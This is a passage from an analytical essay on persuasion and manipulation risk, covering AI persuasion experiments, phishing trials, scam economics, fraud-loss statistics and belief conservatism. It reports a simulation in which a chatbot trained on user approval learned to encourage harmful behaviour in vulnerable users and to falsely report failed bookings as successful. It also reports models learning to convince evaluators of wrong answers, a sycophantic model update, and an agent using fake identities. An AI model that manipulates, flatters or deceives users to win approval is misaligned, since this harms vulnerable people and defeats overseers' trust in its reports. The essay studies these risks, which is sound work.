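where e is how far the best of the replies lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000. If s is 1 point and r is 0.5, choosing from 12 replies gains 0.8 points, and the persuader would need about 1,000 replies to double that. If the replies are more alike, with an s of 0.3, choosing from 12 gains only about 0.2 points. A wider range of replies therefore helps more than a longer list. The researchers chose only between replies written under the same instruction,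 and they think that choosing across different strategies could work better.

But this search mostly found what works on people in general. With the open models, the chosen replies contained about one more factual claim per conversation, and a slightly larger share of the claims were inaccurate. Giving the reward model information about the individual added less than a point to the gain.

Researchers can also train the model itself to be more persuasive, but the results conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain. Dalmiere and colleagues, who showed 835 Americans written arguments on ten issues, found that a model trained on persuasive texts was more persuasive than one trained only on conspiracy material (d = 0.30). Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost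 nothing (d = 0.03). In the same experiment, GPT-4's arguments did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger studies of GPT-4's persuasiveness.

### Learning from users' approval

The reward model only selects replies, but developers also use feedback to change how a model behaves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle several times.

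In one setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority whom the researchers called "gameable" approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Each user came with a short background description, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

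Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned this without being instructed to manipulate anyone, because those users rewarded the encouragement. It did the same when the descriptions of these users didn't say they were gullible.

Because the chatbot treated 98% of users well, it scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, the chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After the researchers filtered out such conversations, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

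The simulation supports premise 3 more strongly than the tailoring experiments do. The chatbot didn't need to try several tactics on each new user, because it had already learned from other users which signs went with which weakness. A chatbot trained this way could flatter Maria in its first reply if she wrote like people who had rewarded flattery. However, the researchers decided in advance that some users would be vulnerable, how those users would respond, and that their descriptions would differ from other users'. Real people may not give such clear signs. The training also rewarded the chatbot for winning users' approval, which is easier than getting Maria to give up her savings.

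Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human ratings made a language model better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers were right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. In both cases the model learned behaviour that worked on many people, so neither is an example of a model singling out a vulnerable few, which would be harder to notice.

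### What a search for someone's weak spot needs

As in any test of messages, a persuader searching for the right argument needs an outcome he can measure. The only outcome Maria's caller sees is whether she signs, and once she does, he no longer needs the information. If he relies on an earlier sign of success, such as how long she stays on the phone, he may find the approach that keeps her talking rather than the one that gets her to sign.

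Finding the argument that works on a particular person also takes many tries. Suppose a shop sends Maria one message a day, and she clicks on 5% of those that mention other customers and 10% of those that quote experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the shop would need to send about 430 messages of each type, which would take more than two years. It could act on weaker evidence and accept more mistakes, or combine Maria's clicks with those of similar customers. Combining clicks is much faster, but it works only if people who resemble Maria respond as she does. A caller who experiments on Maria alone also risks losing her with each failed attempt.

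Finally, what persuades the target has to stay the same during the search. Over two years Maria may change jobs, lose interest in experts or learn to ignore the shop. The attempts themselves can change her, since an argument that surprised her the first time may bore her the second. A search across thousands of people is less affected by this, because each of them can hear an argument for the first time.

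These requirements give a service that talks to millions of people every day and sees how they react an advantage over one that has a single conversation with each person. For example, it could learn which signs of loneliness go with a willingness to pay for more conversation, and apply that to a new user. Maria's caller can still ask what worries her about her savings and listen to the answer, as salespeople have long done.

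## Scams and phishing, where one victim is enough

A scammer who can send one message to thousands of people doesn't need to find Maria's weak spot. He can wait for someone the message works on. Premise 4, that one success is enough, is most convincing here. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and each has a 1% chance of clicking the link in a phishing email, a fraudulent message that tries to get people to reveal a password or install harmful software. The formula for 20 levers also applies to 1,000 people, and it gives a 99.996% chance that at least one employee clicks. If the company halves the click rate, the chance is still 99.3%. To reduce the chance to 50%, the company would have to cut the click rate to 0.07%, or about one click for every 1,400 emails.

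A manipulator targeting one person does badly if people who resist one tactic also resist the others. But a company is no safer because a few employees do most of the clicking. If ten employees click on every phishing link and the other 990 never click, the average click rate is only 1%, but an attacker who emails all of them is certain to get at least one click.

Halving the click rate, say from ten expected clicks to five, is useful if each click causes a separate loss, but it achieves almost nothing if one stolen password gives the attacker everything he wants.

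### Phishing trials in large organisations

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on only 5.7% of the emails, but 32% of employees clicked at least once, and 25% went on to do something dangerous, such as entering login details.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system that sent its staff one simulated phishing email a month. In the first month, 9.7% of them clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

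These results help show how much the same people fall for different emails, which determines how much a manipulator gains from having many tactics. The hospital's ten emails had click rates from 1.8%, for a message about an Outlook password, to 30.8%, for one about holiday policy. If the same susceptible people had clicked every time, only about 31% of employees would ever have clicked. If each email had worked on people independently, about 65% would have. The actual figure was 56%, which is closer to the independent case, as the single-flaw argument requires.

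The employees didn't necessarily have different weak spots, though. Someone who misses an email because she is busy on Tuesday may click on a similar one on Thursday. Either way, the attacker benefits from trying again.

Training made little difference. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. Four groups saw some form of training when they clicked on a phishing email, and the fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, while the choice of email could change the rate by 29 points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

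In the trial that Lain and colleagues analysed, employees whom the company sent to a voluntary training page clicked more often afterwards than those who got no training (3,593 clicks compared with 3,087). In a follow-up survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. A later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), also found signs that training can make employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, training helped slightly in that experiment, but no more than emails warning people about the consequences of failing another test.

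*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more encouraging. It followed more than 1,300 employees and found that regular simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. But susceptibility can also fall over time if later emails are less convincing, so a comparison with untrained people who receive the same emails is more reliable. Even if training does roughly halve the click rate, a company of 1,000 would still be almost certain to have someone click.

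### Phishing emails written by AI

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues tested spear phishing, or phishing aimed at a particular person, on 101 participants in four groups. An AI tool gathered information about each target and wrote a personalised email. Of the people who received the AI's emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. The share was 56% for AI emails with some human involvement and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

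Each group had about 25 people, so the AI could actually be considerably better or worse than the experts. The comparison with ordinary phishing doesn't isolate the effect of personal information, because the emails may also have differed in overall quality. Still, personalisation could easily matter more in phishing than in political persuasion, because the email only has to look relevant enough to open.

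A higher click rate matters most when the attacker has few possible targets. If he can reach only five people with access to an account, a 12% click rate gives him a 47% chance of at least one click, and a 54% rate gives him a 98% chance. If he can target thousands of employees, either rate makes at least one click almost certain.

A more recent test, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), asked participants how suspicious they found AI-written emails, real phishing emails and harmless ones. It didn't measure clicks, because sending the AI's emails to the people they targeted would have raised serious ethical concerns. Suspicion ratings can show whether AI writes convincing emails, but not how many people would click.

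### Why scammers send implausible messages

Many scams need a conversation as well as a click, and conversations take time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why emails that promise a share of a secret fortune often mention Nigeria, although many people associate the country with scams. In one online collection, 51% of scam emails named Nigeria and another 34% named other West African countries.

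Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence, and most people who reply will back out before they pay. Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the scammer's net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer needs each success to bring in at least 99 times what a failure costs just to break even. Herley guessed that perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for the Nigerian scam, in which case a success would have to bring in about 10,000 times what a failure costs. The scammer therefore has to be selective, but he can't see who is gullible. An absurd story solves this problem, because anyone who would later have asked a relative or searched online ignores it from the start.

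In this invented example, a scammer emails a million people, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 300 |
| People who pay | 90 | 60 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $20 | −$20,000 | $114,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs 10 cents | $179,000 | $119,970 |

At $20 a conversation, the plausible email finds more victims but loses money.

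Herley's model also suggests that most people can escape being scammed even if everyone has a different weak spot. Suppose there are 10,000 scams and each works on a different one in 10,000 people, so that everyone is vulnerable to exactly one. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in 20 times what a failure costs, and the scammer can pick out the likelier victim from a pair of people 90% of the time. His most profitable strategy catches fewer than 1% of people, because looking for each scam's few victims costs too much. He could make more money if he recognised victims more accurately, but to learn how, he would first have to find a good number of them.

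So a vulnerable person can be safe because too few others share her weakness. This protection depends on failures costing the scammer something.

### What cheap AI labour changes

Herley notes that an attack that costs nothing is profitable as long as it has some victims, so the attacker has no reason to hold back. Spam already costs almost nothing to send, and AI could bring the cost of conversations close to zero too. In the example above, the plausible email becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than about $6. Scammers would then have less reason to tell absurd stories, so people could no longer rely on absurdity as a warning sign. Scams that work on very few people could become worth running. Some people waste scammers' time with fake replies, but this would do much less harm to a scammer who uses a machine to reply.

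Romance-baiting scams show how much labour AI could replace. The scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), these scams depend on trafficked or coerced workers in guarded compounds, who manage dozens of conversations at once. The researchers also ran a controlled seven-day study of people's conversations with a language model in this role, which could cover only the early part of such a relationship.

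The FBI already sees scammers using AI to write fake profiles and scripts. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, records $19 million in 2025 losses to romance scams with a likely link to AI, about 2% of all reported romance scam losses. For investment scams, the figure was $632 million, or about 7%. The report notes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, so the true shares are probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

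AI doesn't remove every obstacle for scammers. A target is worth pursuing only if she has money, nobody stops her from sending it, and the transfer can't be reversed. Herley notes that criminals can steal millions of passwords but still have to recruit people to move the money out.

### Who loses money

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The average loss per complaint varied greatly by type of crime.

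| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |

Phishing fits premise 4 best, since one click can be enough, but it has by far the lowest average loss in the table. That low average partly reflects how the FBI sorts complaints, because a theft that began with a phishing email may appear under another heading. Investment fraud brings in the most money, but the scammer has to keep the victim convinced through repeated payments. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier by email, is the worst case for the defender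 because a single bank transfer can cost a company a very large sum.

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* attributes about half of the 2025 losses to investment scams. Scammers most often made contact by text message, but victims lost the most in total to scammers who contacted them through social media. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more.

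The FBI and FTC totals shouldn't be added, because the FTC also collects reports from other agencies. Both totals leave out victims who never file a report. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148 billion, more than seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

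Older people lose the most. People aged 60 and over made about a fifth of the complaints to the FBI but reported 37% of the losses. Their average loss was $38,500, compared with about $5,000 for people in their twenties. This doesn't show that older people are easier to fool, since they also tend to have more savings to lose. In the company trial, employees over 60 were among the least likely to fall for phishing, and those aged 18 and 19 were the most likely, though people over 60 who still have a job may be unusually alert.

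Few of the people scammers contact seem to lose money, though nobody counts those who delete the message. Complaints about investment fraud come to roughly one for every 4,700 Americans. Even if the true number of victims is many times higher, a scammer who contacts a million people can be almost certain of finding a victim, while each person contacted can be fairly confident of not being one.

### Barriers after the first mistake

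An employee who clicks may still meet other barriers. In the trial Lain and colleagues analysed, the company put a warning on some suspicious emails. People clicked on about 10% of the emails without a warning and about 3.5% of those with one. A detailed explanation of why the email looked suspicious worked no better than a short general warning.

Colleagues can also protect each other. Employees in the same trial used a button for reporting suspicious emails to report 9% of the simulated ones. Emailing more people gives an attacker more chances to succeed, but it also makes a report more likely. If 100 people receive an email and each has a 9% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99.99%. Lain and colleagues estimated that the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. A report can't help someone who has already clicked, but it lets the company delete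 the email from everyone else's inbox. In the last five months of the trial, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns with 28,830 emails.

A login code is a second barrier after the password, but a caller who poses as the bank can ask for both and get past the two barriers at once. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeovers, with losses of $360 million.

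Another person's refusal can also stop an AI. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to try to win over a software maintainer, who refused.

Banks can sometimes stop a payment after the victim has sent it. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. In one of these cases, a bank froze an account in March after someone completing a property deal complained that an email falsely claiming to be from a title company had told them to send more than $1.3 million there. The next month an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to check the payment, and the sending bank recalled the money.

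The 58% applies only to cases where the FBI could act, usually because someone complained quickly. The frozen money equals about 3% of all reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which victims often send directly to the scammer, so there may be no bank to hold the payment.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to discover the fraud, and victims often don't suspect anything. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million. One man had been about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement account. In his position, Maria would benefit from waiting two weeks before paying only if she spoke to her daughter or her bank in the meantime.

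## How long changes of mind last and how far persuasion reaches

A scammer keeps the money even if his victim regrets the payment the next day. But a person who has been persuaded can change her mind back, so for beliefs, premise 4 (that one success is enough) depends on how long a change of mind lasts.

### How much is left after a month and after ten months

To measure persistence, researchers ask the same people the same questions again later and compare them with a control group. The table shows how much of the original effect remained in four studies. The last is the 2024 experiment in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue people out of conspiracy theories.

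| Study | Persuader and topic | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o on UK policy | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbot on US immigration policy | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Video of a teacher on the same policy | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | AI models on UK policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
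| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026 | Human persuaders on the same policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo against conspiracy theories | 2 months | Almost all |

The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining effect could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than their main results. But an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

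Immediately after talking to the AI, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it. Many of them had probably changed back by September, since so little of the average shift remained by then.

Opinions seem to slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, as it did in the first month of the 2025 study, only 0.01% would remain after ten months. In the later study, 14% remained, which would fit a steady loss of about 18% a month. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

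If we treat the fading as people changing back, we can put these rates into the earlier formula for a campaign that wins over 5% of its opponents each week. At the fast rate, about 19% of converts change back each week, and the campaign never holds more than about a fifth of the population. At the slow rate, about 4% of converts change back each week, and the campaign ends up with a little over half.

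The conspiracy experiment is the exception. Perhaps people who have heard a specific rebuttal of their theory rarely find a good reason to return to it, whereas people keep hearing both sides of a tax dispute. Party loyalty may be at the other extreme. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that AI conversations had an effect of just 0.8% on hypothetical party preferences a week later. The model was weaker than today's, and its conversations had only 65% of the immediate effect of conversations with people.

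The effect on donations faded too. Participants who had talked to the AI about Save the Children gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on what they gave, though the charity still had the money from the first donation.

### Campaigns and canvassers

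In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign advertising and contact have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Early contact could also sway voters immediately afterward, but the effect faded before election day.

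Voters seem hardest to persuade in the last weeks of a general election, because by then most know which party they support and have heard plenty from both sides. This makes a false story on the eve of an election less of a threat.

Deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen to voters and exchange personal stories with them, has done better. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2020 they reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the first, arguments alone had no effect, but adding an exchange of stories to the same conversations shifted attitudes for at least four months (d = 0.08).

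An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, it equals 2 points. The AI's effect was about that size after five to ten months, though it was far larger at first.

The canvassing results also make it less clear which method persuades best over time. Chatbots told to use deep canvassing persuaded people least in the 2025 experiments, but those rankings come from opinions measured straight after the conversation. A method with a smaller initial effect could be ahead months later if less of it fades. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, which Broockman and Kalla helped run, in which high-quality, non-judgemental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. If deep canvassing does have an advantage, it may come from the stories rather than the listening.

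### The cost of getting someone to listen

A persuasive message also has to reach people. The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, a shorter version of McGuire's chain. Almost all experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to take part. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold such demanding political conversations outside a survey.

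According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of the voters replied. At that rate, 100,000 texts would bring 1,700 replies. If the conversations raised support among those who replied by 13 percentage points, roughly the effect in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the campaign would gain about 220 supporters, or 0.2% of the people it texted. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the response rate would gain it another 220.

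In practice, response rates and audience sizes can grow much more than persuasiveness can, as Ben Tappin argues in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. An advertisement that moves a million viewers by a tenth of a point each has more total effect than a chatbot that moves 5,000 people by 13 points each.

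Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of both of Zaller's steps. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either talked to a chatbot about whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the idea, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive. In a second experiment on three issues, a newer chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

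The researchers then ran simulations of what a real campaign would pay. They estimated a cost of $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot and $100 for each voter persuaded by traditional methods. The basic calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who change their mind

If it costs $5 to get a voter into a conversation and 1 in 10 then changes their mind, each persuaded voter costs $50. If 1 in 20 does, each costs $100.

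The estimate assumes that voters would respond like paid survey participants. If it counts everyone who changes their mind immediately, it also ignores that the effect fades. With 57% of the effect left after five weeks, each voter still persuaded by then would cost between $85 and $130. The same correction raises the traditional figure to almost $180, so chatbots would still cost less.

A low price per voter is useful only if a campaign can buy enough voters at that price. A television advertisement can reach millions of people in an evening, but nobody has a reliable way of getting millions of undecided voters to chat with a campaign's bot. Chen and colleagues therefore concluded that traditional methods were much easier to scale up and that chatbots didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. The version published in 2026 still found that traditional methods scale better, according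 to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

### Rival messages

Most experiments on AI persuasion present one side, but voters usually hear several. Druckman's review of persuasion research lists competition and time among the settings that affect whether persuasion works. In 2007 Dennis Chong and Druckman found that competition between opposing messages changed their influence but didn't eliminate it, and that a message's quality mattered more than how often people heard it.

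If two campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out. This would be a small example of Christiano's strategy-stealing, which fails if one side has a better model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access, model developers would have an advantage because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

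### The dispute over missing real-world effects

By late 2026, AI had beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments, and several writers asked why nobody could see the consequences. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, addressed this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks the experiments are right about what AI can do, but that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an established opinion is harder still. Writing in September, before the midterms, he expected these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

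Tadepalli wrote two weeks after the elections and concluded that laboratory persuasion doesn't carry over to the real world. He offers three kinds of evidence:

- **Elections:** Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If AI had been changing minds, Tadepalli argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls.
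- **Foreign influence:** OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.
- **Social media:** Investigators found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

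The evidence from the polls is weak. Polls can be off by four points for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement also differs from the long conversations that did so well in experiments. And if a chatbot campaign gains 0.2% of the people it texts, a four-point polling error would hide its effect, even if the chatbot were as persuasive as it is in the laboratory. Tadepalli's response rate of 1.7% is more informative, and it fits Simon's explanation. It shows that most people didn't start talking to the chatbot, but it is little evidence of how persuasive the chatbot was with those who did.

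Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess, made before the midterms, is that AI's broad persuasive ability, including building relationships and holding attention, lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. But Linch also gives a reason to think tests can underestimate AI. When contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments for OpenAI, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's secret Reddit experiment, AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. The two figures measure different things, and the unpublished Zurich result came from accounts with invented personal histories, which an ethical experiment can't use.

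The Zurich case supports another reply to Tadepalli, that successful covert persuasion may go unnoticed. The forum's users learned about the experiment because the researchers told the moderators. The influence operations that OpenAI catches may also be the clumsier ones. But unseen operations can't count as evidence that AI persuasion works, and an operation large enough to swing an election would be harder to hide.

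Campaigns have also adopted chatbots recently. Only a few used them to text voters in 2026, and they may get better at starting conversations. Tadepalli's search leaves out fraud, where the FBI already links large losses to AI.

The most serious reply is that some AI systems already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to influence its users wouldn't need to text strangers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* extends the point to a future AI that a person might be unable to avoid, and that could reach her allies and shape almost everything she sees on social media. The midterms don't test what such a system could do, because the campaigns had to find their own audience.

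Regular conversations could also make up for fading. Suppose a chatbot moves someone by 10 points each month and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The shift straight after each conversation would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, and drop to about 7 before the next. Repetition would sustain the change without making it much larger than the first conversation did. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which researchers haven't tested.

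If Maria's money has already left her account, it won't help her that the caller's influence later fades. But the caller can't persuade her unless she answers the phone.

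## Stubbornness about beliefs as a protection

Even when people listen to a persuader, they usually change their minds less than his evidence, taken at face value, would justify. Psychologists call this belief conservatism and have mostly treated it as an error, but it also makes people harder to manipulate. They don't have to recognise which weakness the persuader is targeting, because they can discount frightening claims, flattering claims and claims about their colleagues in the same way.

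### Two bags of chips

The psychologist Ward Edwards studied the discount with poker chips. Suppose one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random, without saying which, and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then say how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

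Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the correct answer. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other one, and a blue chip is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, so the odds in favour of the mostly red bag are

(0.7 / 0.3)^4 = 29.6 to 1

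Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, describes two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before the next draw, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say between 70% and 80%. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

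The discount is easier to describe in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), because pieces of evidence then add together. Both bags were equally likely at the start, so the log-odds begin at zero, and the 12 chips should raise them to 3.39, the logarithm of 29.6. Someone who gives the evidence only 0.3 of its proper weight reaches 1.02, or odds of 2.8 to 1, and answers 73%. Edwards's estimate corresponds to weights of 0.2 to 0.5 and answers of 66% to 84%.

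Edwards thought most of the discount arose because people understood what each chip meant but couldn't combine the evidence from several. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the discount stayed about the same as participants saw more chips and that it shrank when each chip was weaker evidence.

### A sender who chooses what to show

The answer of 97% assumes random draws. In the classic experiments the draws often weren't random, because the experimenter could tell the colours by touch and pull out the chip he wanted. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argued that participants may have been right not to trust him fully. They simulated a person who follows Bayes' rule but thinks the experimenter reports the colour of a random chip correctly only 60% of the time. This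 simulated person was conservative in the same ways as real participants. By the same formula, someone who thought the experimenter was right just under two-thirds of the time should answer 73%. The simulation shows only that suspicion could produce the results, since they tested no new participants.

Maria has much better reasons to suspect her caller. Suppose 70% of a sound fund's clients are satisfied, compared with 30% of a bad fund's, and she initially thinks his fund is equally likely to be either. He reads her eight good reviews and four lukewarm ones. If he picked them at random, she should be 97% sure that the fund is sound. If he has hundreds of reviews to choose from, he could find this mix for either kind of fund, so the reviews aren't evidence either way and she should stay at 50%. If she thinks there is just a one in ten chance that he arranged the mix, she should be 74% sure.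 A small suspicion therefore justifies most of the caution that looked like an error with the chips.

People don't discount all evidence, however, and can overreact when it is weak. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. When at least two-thirds of a deck's cards belonged to its main suit, participants changed their minds too little. When the share was below 60%, they changed their minds too much, treating very weak evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they settle for a moderate change.

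A persuader with many weak arguments could exploit this. Twelve cards of the same suit, each from a deck with 52% of that suit, justify 72% confidence. Someone who treated every card as twice as strong as it was would reach 87%. Chatbots that make dozens of claims in a conversation may benefit in the same way. This is uncertain because participants saw one card at a time, and Edwards's results suggest that people combine evidence badly.

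### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. These mechanisms, which the paper calls epistemic vigilance, check whether a speaker is honest and competent and whether the claim is plausible.

Sperber and colleagues argue from evolution. Listening to others is very useful, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and speakers sometimes gain by deceiving. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. People still talk to each other constantly, which suggests that listeners judge whom and what to believe well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide,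 but only because everyone watches, at least a little, where the others are going.

Some experiments seem to contradict this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught people invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and told them right afterwards whether each was true. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that they believed first and checked later. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star, so nobody had a reason to check. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with statements that would matter to a listener if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the effect of distraction disappeared.

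The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, concludes more broadly that people are hard to fool. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people compare messages with what they already believe, adjust their trust to a source's competence and goodwill, and examine arguments critically. This fits the weak effects of most election campaigns and the experiments in which higher stakes made people less responsive to irrelevant cues.

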